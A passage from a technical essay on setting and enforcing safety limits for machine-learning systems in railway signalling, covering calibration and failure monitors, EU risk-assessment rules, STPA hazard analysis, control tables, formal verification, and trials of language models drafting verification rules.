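Calibration also tends to break down on inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) limits safety claims to a system's operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers design it. Its example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe, for which a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear too few times in the training images. Training can also fail to teach the model a particular sign.

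Conditions can change after installation without anyone touching the software. Hodge and colleagues mention ageing camera mounts that vibrate more, and rain or fog heavier than the designers expected. An attacker can also create unfamiliar inputs by making small changes to an image that cause a model to misread it.

Some methods offer firmer guarantees than a raw confidence score. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues discuss robustness certificates, which prove that a model's answer will stay the same if the input changes by less than a stated amount. These certificates help against tampering, but they don't prove that the answer is correct, because a wrong answer can be just as stable.

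Conformal prediction uses a separate set of examples to measure how far a model's outputs tend to be off, and widens them accordingly. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) applied it to images taken from the train driver's viewpoint. They enlarged the boxes that a detector draws around signals until the boxes met a preset probability of success. The guarantee holds on average, and only while new images resemble those used for the measurement. To guarantee a railway-level error rate of 1.7 in 100 billion this way, engineers would need about 60 billion example images.

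#### Errors that redundant models share

Railways often get high reliability by combining several less reliable channels, and requiring two models to agree might do the same if their misses are independent. If each model misses an obstacle once in 1,000 times, both would then miss it once in a million. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* relies on this kind of independence between redundant channels.

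Models trained on similar data tend to fail on similar inputs. Suppose two models each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the second misses one in ten of those the first misses. Both will then miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 times, a hundred times more often than if their errors were independent. Asking the same model again a moment later helps even less when the next image is almost identical. *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* finds learned components far short of the safety targets in a railway example and a road example, and questions both remedies, along with letting a model decline to answer. Pairing a camera with a radar or an axle counter is better, because snow on a lens does not affect an axle counter.

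### Recent tests of calibration and failure detection

Results from 2025 and 2026 show progress, but most come from outside the railway. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) presents the first set of standard perception tests designed for railways. Its five challenges cover finding tracks, objects and vegetation, following moving objects, and estimating the train's own movement from a single camera. None measures calibration or how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

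The nearest evidence comes from road scenes. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether a model is more uncertain about kinds of object left out of its training than about familiar ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard model scored 0.425 on one data set and 0.463 on another, where it was almost completely certain about both kinds of object. The paper's new method gave a more useful uncertainty signal, but its performance was still moderate. On familiar objects in the first data set, its expected calibration error was 0.132, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average.

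A further weakness of object detectors is that they attach confidence only to the objects they find. If a detector misses a person, there may be no score to question. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied such misses in YOLOv8, a widely used detector that found 64.3% of the people in a standard collection of photographs. They first tried three established methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs. On the same kind of measure, these scored only 52 to 54% at identifying photographs in which the detector had missed someone. Many of the misses occurred in ordinary photographs, with nothing unfamiliar to recognise.

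The researchers' own monitor compares the detector's internal data with that of a second, more general vision model and treats a mismatch as a warning. It scored 93% on ordinary photographs and averaged 80% across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with older methods favours their monitor, because they trained it on labelled examples of misses and the older methods had none.

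In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, which is a large improvement, but it still missed about one in six. In bad weather, the share found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The absence of a warning from such a monitor is therefore far too weak a reason to remove a restriction, although a warning is a good reason to add one.

### People make mistakes too

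The best reply to these arguments is that railways already trust people, who err far more often than once in a billion hours. Thomas and Conrad cite a rough assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours, which is a million times the strict SIL 4 rate. Trains in Britain passed signals at danger (stop) without authority 306 times in 2024/25, 6% more than before, according to RSSB, the country's Rail Safety and Standards Board. If a model makes fewer mistakes than a driver or a signaller, it may seem unfair to hold it to a stricter standard.

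The comparison leaves out the equipment that guards against human error. RSSB explains that Britain's Train Protection and Warning System, where fitted, applies the emergency brake when a train passes a red signal. In the five years to 2024/25, Britain had two fatal train accidents, while trains passed hundreds of signals at danger each year. RSSB's *Ensuring a safe and reliable service* says human performance has reached its limit in reducing this risk and calls for a strategy on train protection. Railways dealt with human error by putting hard limits on what people can do, and they can put the same limits on a model.

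A fair comparison therefore puts both the person and the model behind an interlocking. Suppose a signaller requests a dangerous route once in 1,000 hours and the interlocking has an undetected dangerous fault for one hour in 10 million. The two coincide once in 10 billion hours. Now suppose a model makes a tenth as many dangerous requests but can bypass the interlocking when its confidence is high enough. If its dangerous requests are among those it is confident about, one takes effect every 10,000 hours, which is a million times as often as with the signaller and the interlocking.

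The quality of requests still matters when an interlocking checks them. Gabler and Hiremath worry that if an automatic route setter keeps sending unsafe requests, the interlocking will eventually accept one. Repeated requests don't weaken a working interlocking, but each extra one raises the chance that an unsafe request arrives during a fault.

Human error rates are also less certain than they look. To calculate the rate at which drivers fail to stop at red signals, analysts need to know how often drivers approach them. Zhao, Stow and Harrison write that the industry's estimates of this relied on driver surveys with significant shortcomings, and they developed a method that uses live train data instead. Error counts also leave out the mistakes that people catch, as the signaller at Nidderau did when he sent the emergency stop. Richard Hines, Britain's chief inspector of railways, writes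 in *Chief Inspector's review* that a safe railway is "not created by systems alone" and depends on people's daily judgement.

The reply is much stronger where a person is the last safeguard. Thomas and Conrad report research suggesting that drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. They also report that safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains, considers an appropriate target for perception to be a 1% chance of failure each time the system is needed. A model could plausibly beat the driver at this task, and one failure in a billion hours would be the wrong standard for it to meet.

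Override commands also rely on a person's judgement, so a model that made fewer errors than signallers could in principle save lives by issuing them. But signallers at different stations seldom make the same mistake for the same reason, whereas a hundred copies of a model share every flaw. The railway can also improve the equipment instead of choosing between a person and a model. For instance, the technical block on substitute signals suggested after Bad Aibling would protect against a wrong command from either.

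## How are the limits identified?

In the European Union, a railway that wants to give an AI a new task must follow the common safety method for risk assessment, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). This method produces a list of hazards and the measures that control each one, and engineers can derive hard limits from that list.

Suppose the railway at the example station wants a learned traffic management model to send route requests straight to the interlocking, with no signaller in between. The company making the change, called the proposer, first uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. It considers the credible worst outcome of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, whether it can monitor and reverse the change, and the combined effect of earlier small changes. A change that is not significant needs only a documented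 justification. This change would be hard to classify that way, because it is new and removes the signaller, who could question a request.

### From a system definition to an accepted risk

The proposer next describes the system, including its purpose, the people in it, its boundary, its existing safety measures and the assumptions behind the assessment. One assumption at the example station is that the track circuits detect every train on track 1. Writing this down may prompt someone to ask whether rust on the rails could prevent the circuits from detecting a train.

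A team with wide-ranging expertise then looks for all "reasonably foreseeable" hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident. Each hazard, such as "signal A clears into an occupied track", goes into a hazard record with its safety measures and the organisation responsible for it. If another company, such as the interlocking's supplier, is responsible for a measure, the hazard counts as controlled only after that company has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. An independent assessment body checks the process and its results.

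The proposer can show in three ways that a risk is acceptable:

- **Code of practice.** This is a written set of rules that controls a hazard when people apply it correctly. If the interlocking follows recognised signalling rules for occupied tracks, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis.
- **Reference system.** A similar system must already have proved safe in use, with similar functions, interfaces and conditions. Conventional automatic route setting might qualify, because the interlocking checks its requests in the same way, but the proposer would have to assess any differences in how the model behaves.
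- **Explicit estimation.** Where neither of these covers the hazard, the proposer estimates the risk itself, in numbers, in words or both.

For explicit estimation, the regulation gives design targets for failures of technical functions:

| Accident to which a failure could lead directly | Typical consequences | Highest failure rate per operating hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ |
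| Critical | Very few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ |

Besides achieving a low failure rate, the proposer must use recognised safety and quality processes to control systematic failures. These failures recur whenever the same inputs or conditions do, as with the wagon hidden by low winter sun.

"Directly" means no other failure has to happen first. An unsafe route request does not lead directly to a collision, because the interlocking would also have to fail. In such cases, the regulation allows a less demanding target if the proposer can show that barriers outside the system achieve the same level of safety.

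Override commands have no such barrier behind them. The regulation's definition of a technical system excludes human operators and their actions, so the design targets do not apply to a signaller's decision to light a substitute signal. If a model made that decision, a mistake would be a technical failure that could lead directly to a collision, and explicit estimation would limit the rate of such failures to 10⁻⁹.

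The EU is reviewing Regulation 402/2013 but has not yet replaced it. In August 2026 the EU railway agency's guidance page, ERA's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, still presented it as the regulation that applies. Its design targets date from a 2015 amendment. *CSM Review vision document* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) made the agency's case for a review. On 24 June 2026 the committee of member states backed a mandate for the review by consensus, according to the Swedish transport agency's minutes, Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026). The mandate calls for a clearer distinction between significant and minor changes and clearer duties for companies that share or transfer risks, but the minutes mention no change to the design targets.

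### Dividing a hazard rate among functions

The design targets apply to single functions, but one hazard can have several causes. Under the European standard EN 50126, engineers set a tolerable hazard rate for the hazard as a whole and divide it among the functions that could cause it. Each function's share determines its SIL.

Suppose the railway tolerates one collision in 5 billion hours from signal A clearing into an occupied track, and expects one wrong clearance in ten to end in a collision. The tolerable hazard rate is then one wrong clearance in 500 million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If either a missed train or an error in the interlocking's logic can cause the hazard alone, their rates add up:

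λ(detection) + λ(interlocking) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

An equal split gives each function 10⁻⁹, which is SIL 4. Engineers may divide the total unequally if one function is harder to build, but the shares cannot add up to more than the total.

Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) applies the common safety method to driverless trains. Engineers from manufacturers and national railways analysed 39 functions of the software that would drive the train, react to incidents in the driver's place and handle data from the trackside. For each output, they considered what would happen if the function acted when it should not, failed to act, acted too early or too late, or acted wrongly.

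Codes of practice covered few of the hazards because they assume a driver is present. For example, under the existing rule for passenger alarms, the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge an alarm within ten seconds. A driver can override the braking, but without a driver the same rule could stop a burning train in a tunnel. Driverless metros differed too much from main-line railways to serve as a reference system.

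The team therefore estimated most hazards explicitly. It started from the regulation's targets and relaxed them where an independent barrier reduced the risk. These barriers were technical, such as automatic train protection, or human, such as an attendant checking that a train is empty. The team also considered physical conditions. For example, a train with its brake left off rolls away only if the track slopes.

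Six functions kept the strictest rate of 10⁻⁹, including opening the doors and reading in the description of the track ahead. Fourteen needed no safety integrity level (SIL). One of these was calculating the maximum speed, which makes sense because train protection supervises speed independently.

The designers wanted the driving software to need no SIL, so that it would stay compatible with trains that still have a driver, but Europe's Rail found that some of its functions did need one. The proposed remedies included more independent barriers and having other, safety-rated software supervise the dangerous outputs. One suggestion was for train protection to keep the doors shut wherever the train is not properly aligned with a platform, which would place a hard limit on the driving software.

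How much such a barrier helps depends on how often someone tests it. Suppose the driving software wrongly orders the doors open at a rate of λ per hour, and the barrier develops a hidden fault at a rate of μ per hour. If staff test the barrier every T hours, a fault stays hidden for T/2 hours on average, so:

rate of dangerous openings ≈ λ × μT/2

With λ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 10⁻⁶ and a daily test, the result is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the 10⁻⁹ target. With a yearly test it is 4.4 × 10⁻⁸, 44 times the target.

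The formula also assumes that the software and the barrier fail independently. If one wrong order in 100 comes from a faulty position reading that also makes the barrier fail, those cases alone produce 10⁻⁷ dangerous openings per hour, a hundred times the target. An enforcing layer therefore needs its own data as well as its own software.

### Finding unsafe actions when nothing has failed

Failure rates are of little help with accidents in which the equipment works, as it did at Bad Aibling. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that covers such accidents. It attributes accidents to unsafe interactions between components as well as to component failures.

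Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. Then they look for unsafe control actions and the scenarios that could cause them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe. The controller may take it in the wrong situation, fail to take it when it is needed, take it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time.

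At the example station, the action is "set a route past signal A". The model requests the route and the interlocking sets it. The model receives data on track occupation, point positions and train numbers.

| How the action goes wrong | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong situation | A train is standing on the chosen track, a route from signal B leads into it, or people are working on it |
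| Withheld | The approaching train has to reach the station urgently, for instance with a fire on board |
| Too early | The train on the chosen track is due to leave but has not yet gone |
| Too late | The model changes the route when the approaching train can no longer stop short of P1 |
| Stopped too soon | The route releases while the train is still approaching or passing over P1 |
| Kept too long | Track 2 stays reserved after the train has left, and staff turn to override commands |

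Analysts can search for dangerous situations systematically. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) does this for the command to close a train's doors, combining the state of the doors, the train's position, whether it is moving and whether someone is in the doorway. For signal A, four yes-or-no conditions are a reasonable start: whether the track is free of trains, opposing routes and workers (three separate conditions), and whether P1 is locked in the right position. These give 16 combinations, only one of which is safe.

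Two limits follow from the table:

1. No route past signal A may lead into a track unless train detection reports it free and no route from signal B leads into it.
2. The route must stay locked until the train has passed over P1, or until signal A has returned to stop and the train has had time to stop.

The interlocking already enforces both, apart from the exception for shunting. A third limit emerges from the scenarios. Suppose the model expects the train on track 1 to leave at 10:02 and requests the route for that moment, but the train is late. The interlocking rejects the request, and the model repeats it. After several rejections the signaller suspects a fault, and the model, which has learned that overrides clear up delays, recommends one. If the signaller agrees, the approaching train runs into the standing one although no component has failed. Hence:

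3. The model may not recommend an override at signal A while train detection reports the chosen track occupied or a route from signal B leads into it.

The scenario also gives the designers a reason to show the signaller why the interlocking rejected each request.

The clearest published figures for this kind of analysis come from trains with human drivers. *System reliability analysis of interactions between ETCS, train drivers and dispatchers* examined one operating procedure with eight control actions and found 27 ways they could be unsafe. Experts helped trace these to 70 scenarios, including missing feedback and drivers or dispatchers who misunderstood the situation. An older method, which examines how components can fail, had found four issues in the same procedure. The counts are not directly comparable, because analysts can split one problem into several scenarios.

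Researchers have also applied STPA to driverless operation. Tang (2019) used it to look for the causes of unsafe situations on a driverless metro. *Safety analyses on the use of tram doors in GoA1 and GoA4* (Tiusanen, Heikkilä and colleagues, 2023) covers doors on trams with a driver and on trams with no staff on board.

### Hard limit or preference?

An analysis can produce dozens of findings, and making them all hard limits would do harm, because unnecessary refusals encourage staff to use override commands. Some findings should remain preferences, which a model may weigh against punctuality or energy use. The regulation does not sort findings this way, but its treatment of severity and barriers suggests a test for doing so.

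The first criterion is severity. If one wrong action cannot kill or seriously injure anyone, the rule can be a preference instead of a hard limit. The second is reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo the action before it does harm. (The regulation uses the word for whether a railway can return to the system it had before a change.) A dispatcher can usually correct a poor order of trains, but nobody can recall a train that is already too close to a hazard to stop in time.

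When an action is both deadly and irreversible, engineers can write a conditional limit, such as "no route into an occupied track", if a trusted source outside the model can check the dangerous condition. If no such source exists, the model should have no access to the action.

An existing barrier can make a new limit unnecessary if it is independent of the model and reliable enough. The model may then request the action. The hazard record should list the barrier so that nobody later removes it without realising that this permission depends on it.

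| Finding | Deadly and irreversible? | Trusted check of the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route past A into an occupied track | Yes | Train detection | Hard limit, which the interlocking already enforces |
| Override recommended against an opposing route | Yes, if the signaller follows the advice | The interlocking's record of routes | New hard limit on recommendations |
| Doors opened away from a platform | Yes | An independent position check, where fitted | New hard limit |
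| Workers' protection lifted | Yes | None | No access for the model |
| Slower train sent first | No | Not needed | Preference |

The second row is a borderline case because a person still has to act on the recommendation. If the signaller counted as a sufficient barrier, the row would be a preference rather than a hard limit. The Bad Aibling collision is a good reason not to count the signaller as sufficient, because the signaller there misread this kind of refusal.

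### What the analysis can miss

No method can show that its list is complete. The regulation requires the list to include only the hazards that a competent team could reasonably foresee. Leveson credits STPA with finding "unknown unknowns" early in development, but *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) says the step that identifies unsafe actions depends heavily on the analyst's expertise. The 70 scenarios in the study of drivers and dispatchers show how much the older method missed, but not how much STPA missed.

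A study can also miss hazards because of its scope. Europe's Rail worked upwards from the software's functions and warned that this could overlook hazards in how people operate the train, such as when they couple trains or evacuate passengers. It also left out sabotage, expecting a separate cybersecurity analysis to cover it. Some in the industry want the law to keep safety and cybersecurity separate too. EIM's *Sector letter to DG MOVE on ERA CSM Review Vision Document* (2025) opposes extending the common safety method to cybersecurity.

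Software updates are another weak point. If a supplier retrains the route-setting model every month, the proposer may judge each update too small to be significant and so never carry out the full assessment. To prevent this, the regulation requires the proposer to consider recent minor changes together. That still relies on the proposer's judgement, and a small change in a learned model's training can alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check.

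A hazard may stay in the design even after analysts have found it. An earlier project had identified problems with the driving software before Europe's Rail began its study. The safety experts gave the designers a list of the problems but had little further contact with them, and some of the problems remained in the next major version of the specification.

The hardest hazards to foresee arise when AI changes how people work. Europe's Rail based the credit it gave human barriers on the task, the working conditions and the level of stress, and automation can change all three. Suppose an assessment relaxes a model's target from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ because a signaller is expected to catch 99 of every 100 dangerous suggestions. After months of good suggestions, the signaller may approve them almost without looking and catch only 90. Ten in 100 then get through instead of one, so the risk is ten times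 what the assessment allowed, although the model has not changed. The railway must keep its hazard record up to date in service, but it would struggle to detect this drop in normal operation because dangerous suggestions are rare. It could measure the drop by inserting dangerous suggestions into simulator sessions and counting how many the signallers reject.

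## How is a limit written so that a machine can check it?

A signaller can follow the rule "never send a train into an occupied track" because people fill in what it leaves out. For a program, the rule must specify which device determines whether the track is occupied, whether the points in front of the track count as part of it, and whether the rule applies only at the moment the signal clears or for as long as it stays clear.

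Signalling engineers specify these details in a control table, also called an interlocking table. *Control Table*, a documentation page for the railway data format railML, describes such tables as sets of track elements and the state each must be in before the entry signal can show proceed.

### A control table for the example station

Suppose the example station has six detection sections. W and E are the approaches to signals A and B, J1 and J2 lie over points P1 and P2, and T1 and T2 are the two station tracks. Route A1 leads from signal A to track 1, and the other route names follow the same pattern. The table covers arrivals only.

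| Route | Sections that must be clear | Points | Conflicting routes | Normal release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | J1, T1 | P1 locked for track 1 | A2, B1, westward departures | Train has left J1 and is in T1 |
| A2 | J1, T2 | P1 locked for track 2 | A1, B2, westward departures | Train has left J1 and is in T2 |
| B1 | J2, T1 | P2 locked for track 1 | B2, A1, eastward departures | Train has left J2 and is in T1 |
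| B2 | J2, T2 | P2 locked for track 2 | B1, A2, eastward departures | Train has left J2 and is in T2 |

A program can already check part of this table. Two routes conflict if they have a section in common:

conflicts(r) = all routes q for which sections(q) ∩ sections(r) ≠ ∅

The symbol ∩ means "the sections that both routes use", and ∅ means "none". Routes A2 and B2 share T2, so a table that left B2 out of the row for A2 would fail the check. Routes A1 and B2 share no sections, so the table allows trains to enter from both ends at once, each onto its own track.

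*Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) compares an interlocking to a mutual exclusion protocol, a set of rules that stops two users from holding the same resource at the same time. In the paper, signalling engineers write the logic in a restricted, unambiguous form of natural language, so they do not have to write formulas.

### From the table to an invariant

An invariant is a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach. The row for A2 gives this one: if signal A shows proceed for route A2, then J1 and T2 are clear, P1 is detected and locked for track 2, and no conflicting route is set. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time, the same rule reads:

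G ( proceed(A2) → clear(J1) ∧ clear(T2) ∧ locked(P1, 2) ∧ ¬set(A1) ∧ ¬set(B2) ∧ ¬set(DW) )

- G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in brackets holds in every state of every possible run.
- The arrow → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".
- ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- clear(T2) means that the detector reports T2 clear, and locked(P1, 2) means that P1 is locked and its own detector confirms that it lies towards track 2.
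- set(DW) means that a route for a westward departure is set.

The G means that the condition must hold at all times. If a wagon rolls onto track 2 after signal A has cleared, clear(T2) becomes false and the program must return the signal to stop. For the same reason, the signal returns to stop behind the arriving train when it enters J1. The program takes a moment to react because it works in cycles of reading inputs, calculating and sending commands. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves its properties for the end of each cycle.

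No term in the formula stands for a model's confidence. The limit on recommending overrides fits the same notation:

G ( recommend_override(A2) → clear(T2) ∧ ¬set(B2) )

### A rule that needs time

A cancelled route has to stay locked until an approaching train has had time to stop, so this limit needs a clock. The trigger, according to railML, is an occupied approach section, which locks the route. Let t(A) be the time since signal A last returned to stop and D the required delay. With ∨ for "or", a first attempt at the rule is:

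G ( cancel(A2) → stop(A) ∧ ( clear(W) ∨ t(A) ≥ D ) )

This version has a dangerous gap. A train that cannot stop passes signal A, leaves W and is now entirely on J1. Since W is clear, the formula allows the cancellation. Track 2 is still empty, so the interlocking could then clear signal B for route B2 and send another train towards the first. The rule also has to require that J1 is clear:

G ( cancel(A2) → stop(A) ∧ clear(J1) ∧ ( clear(W) ∨ t(A) ≥ D ) )

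A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.5 m/s² takes about 67 seconds to stop, so a delay of 90 seconds would leave the driver 23 seconds to react. Section W must also begin before the point where a driver can first learn that signal A is clear.

The timers in Cimatti and colleagues' models count control cycles. If a cycle lasts half a second, a 90-second delay becomes 180 cycles. The count is part of the system's state, so a tool can check the timed rule like any other invariant.

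### Searching every state, or proving every step

A model checker starts from the system's initial state, follows every possible step and tests the formula in each state it reaches. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there. Suppose a programmer forgot to make route A2 check for route B2. The model checker would report that signal B clears for track 2, the signaller then requests route A2, and signal A clears because track 2 is still empty. *Formal Analysis of a Railway Signaling Block Designed in AIDA* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025), an industrial study of the logic that chooses signal colours, reports additional violations found this way. The readable traces were more useful to engineers than a message that a proof had failed.

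Checking is difficult because there are so many states. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations. A British computer interlocking has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states, a number with 603 digits (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*). Early model checkers could handle only small stations. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedies, which include ignoring equipment that cannot affect the property being checked and dividing a large station into parts.

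Proof by induction avoids checking the states one by one. It shows that the invariant holds when the system starts, and that no single step from a state where it holds can break it. SafeCap, a tool by Iliasov and colleagues, needs one small proof for each combination of invariant and possible step. With about 50 invariants and 10,000 steps, that makes about 500,000 proofs, which a computer can manage.

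Induction can raise false alarms because it also considers states that satisfy the invariant but can never occur. Suppose the invariant is only that signals A and B never both show proceed for track 2. The tool may start from a state in which routes A2 and B2 are both set but both signals are still at stop. If the program checks for conflicts only when it sets a route, both signals could then clear. Engineers remove the false alarm by adding and proving a second invariant, that the two routes are never set together.

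### The B method

In the B method, developers build a program and its proof together. They first describe what an operation may do, for example that signal A may clear only if the set of trains on its route is empty. They then refine this description in stages, perhaps replacing the set of trains with a row of bits and a loop that reads them. At each stage, a tool generates proof obligations, the statements someone must prove to show that the more detailed version does only what the earlier one allows. The last version is simple enough for another tool to translate into code.

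Refinement proves that the code follows its specification. Model checking proves that a particular model, such as the logic of one station, always satisfies a given formula. Neither method can show that the specification or the formula was the right one.

The best-known example of the B method is the train protection software of Paris metro line 14, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. Ter Beek and colleagues report that it had more than 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations. People had to prove 8.1% of these obligations, or about 2,250, by hand. The developers did not unit test the safety-critical components, relying on the proofs and on tests of the whole system. The models for the later shuttle at Roissy airport were larger, with 183,000 lines and 43,610 obligations, but the share proved by hand fell to 3.3%.

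Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that nobody had detected a bug in the line 14 software after the proof was complete, either in testing or in more than 20 years of service. They work for ClearSy, the company behind the main B tool, so they have an interest in this record. It is still impressive for a program of that size, although it is little evidence of what the same standard would cost to reach elsewhere. According to ter Beek and colleagues, a Siemens team that used B on New York's Canarsie line concluded that the whole development had cost less than a conventional one would have.

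### Checking real interlockings

Britain began to require automatic checks after interlockings had put the railway into unsafe states on site. In *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models*, Minkowitz traces all the reported incidents to wrong conditions for when points are free to move. Minkowitz's employer, Alstom, built a tool that searches for forbidden states. One such state is a set of points moving to its normal position while a locked stretch of route runs over it. The tool found known errors of three kinds: points that moved without any test, imprecise conditions, and tests that stopped at the boundary with the neighbouring interlocking.

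SafeCap covers more rules. By 2021 it had checked 26 British main-line interlockings, six as trials and 20 in live projects, against up to 55 signalling principles. Iliasov and colleagues give figures for the last three projects:

| Project | Routes | Points | Signals | Possible steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 48 | 83 | 11,078 | 37 s |
| Y | 64 | 29 | 92 | 4,462 | 3 s |
| Z | 190 | 64 | 84 | 112,560 | 265 s |

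Project Z had only about a third more routes than project X but ten times as many possible steps. How engineers write the program affects the difficulty more than the station's size does.

In the trials, SafeCap consistently found the known errors, including ones that engineers had planted, in minutes instead of the weeks that manual checking takes. Some of its findings are plain errors. Others are vulnerabilities, where the program is safe only because of a condition elsewhere that a later change could remove. Some are intentional violations, such as letting a train onto an occupied track to couple to another. The rest are false alarms. An experienced signalling engineer has to sort the findings, and in 2021 the tool still only supplemented manual checks.

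Newer work tries to prove the rules once for all stations. Cimatti and colleagues worked with the Italian infrastructure manager RFI to study a system that authorises track workers to enter the line. They proved 25 safety properties that together bar the system from giving authorisation when its inputs are unsafe. The proofs cover every configuration that meets stated constraints, so a new site only has to be checked against those constraints. People had to supply extra invariants for four of the properties. The generated program had 11,000 to 14,000 lines, and in the fastest version the final proofs of all 25 properties took just over eight minutes.

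Such checks are now routine at several railways. Ter Beek and colleagues report that the French railway SNCF has been verifying its new ARGOS interlockings with a model checker since 2023. The European software standard EN 50716 highly recommends formal methods at every safety integrity level, while its predecessor highly recommended them only at the stricter levels.

Correct software can still receive wrong data about the line, such as an incorrect speed limit or transponder position. Lecomte and colleagues write that people used to spend more than six months checking 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules. Once somebody has written the rules, a solver now does this in minutes.

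### Language models as drafters

Writing the rules is slow, skilled work, and engineers have begun to use language models to write the first draft. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a trial at CLEARSY in which Anthropic's model Claude drafted rules for ETCS data. One rule requires transponders in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. A solver then applies each rule to the data, and an engineer compares the rule with the clause of the standard it is meant to express.

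The team extracted 147 rules from the ETCS specifications. Only 43 can be checked from track data alone, and 22 of those were ready by July 2026. Claude also drafted 60 rules from engineering practice. The team ran the first 42 rules on a test station with planted errors. Twenty-eight passed and seven failed, each because of a planted error. The other seven had nothing to check, for example because the station had no relevant equipment. Reporting these separately matters because an "if ... then" rule is automatically true when its condition never applies. If a draft misspelled the name of signal A, the invariant for A2 could pass every test without checking anything.

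Claude's drafts contained plausible mistakes, such as confusing a position along one stretch of track with a position on the whole line. The tools or a reviewer caught the mistakes that the paper describes. Its main example of a rejected draft is a simulator scenario that looked valid but failed to load because a required checksum step was missing. This shows that the simulator rejects incomplete files, but it doesn't show that the solver would catch an unsafe rule. The human review was still under way, so there are no figures yet for how many bad drafts it catches.

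General tests point to the same weakness. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 language models on writing specifications in TLA+, a formal language for systems with many parts running at once. Most of the five recurring errors it identifies are errors of form, such as wrong symbols or syntax borrowed from other languages, and a parser can catch many of them. A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning is harder to catch. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that conventional verification checks a program against its specification but does little to help people judge whether the specification captures what they intended.

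How much checking a draft needs therefore depends on its use. ter Beek and colleagues suggest that language models could propose the extra invariants that make an inductive proof work. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot make an unsafe program pass, because the prover checks it. A drafted limit has no such protection. If a model left B2 out of the row for A2, and engineers generated both the program and its invariants from that table, every proof would succeed and the two trains could still meet on track 2. The shared-section check would catch this mistake because it uses the track layout instead of the table's list of conflicts. Rules without such an independent check depend mainly on a reviewer's reading and tests with planted errors.

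### What a proof leaves open

The control table for the example station also has a gap that the shared-section check does not catch. Routes A1 and B2 may be set together because they share no section. If the train entering track 1 from the west overruns the stop signal at the far end, it runs onto J2 and can hit the train arriving from the east, even though every invariant derived from the table holds. The usual remedy is an overlap, a stretch of track beyond the stop signal that must also be clear. Adding J2 to the sections for route A1 would make A1 and B2 conflict, so the trains would have to enter one after the other.

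Engineers disagree about how to look for such gaps. Some tools derive the requirement "no collisions and no derailments" directly from the track layout, which can expose a mistake in the control table. Iliasov and colleagues consider it almost hopeless to prove that requirement in the strictest sense, because drivers misjudge their braking and some movements depend on people following procedures. They instead check the program against established signalling principles, and rely on expert review and long operating experience to make those principles complete. The two methods catch different mistakes. A collision check finds the missing overlap only if its model includes drivers who overrun signals. The signalling principles require overlaps, but may not cover a new kind of AI request.

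A proof also assumes that its inputs are accurate. In the formulas, clear(T2) means only that the detector reports T2 as clear, so it stays true even if rust hides a train from a track circuit. Engineers can extend the model to link real train positions to the values in the software. Ter Beek and colleagues describe such a model for Alstom's Urbalis 400 train control system. The system's B proof had established that the software matched its specification, but not that its algorithm kept trains safe. The larger model makes the assumptions about detectors explicit, but someone still has to confirm them on the track.

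The proofs also depend on assumptions about the finished installation. Cimatti and colleagues have yet to prove that the program code in service behaves exactly like the model they verified, and the hardware that runs it needs its own safety case. SafeCap's results hold only if the trackside equipment matches the plans and the wiring matches the data. If an installer swapped the detector inputs for tracks 1 and 2, the proof would still be valid, but signal A could clear for track 1 while a train was standing there.

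## How are limits on signals, points and routes enforced outside the model?

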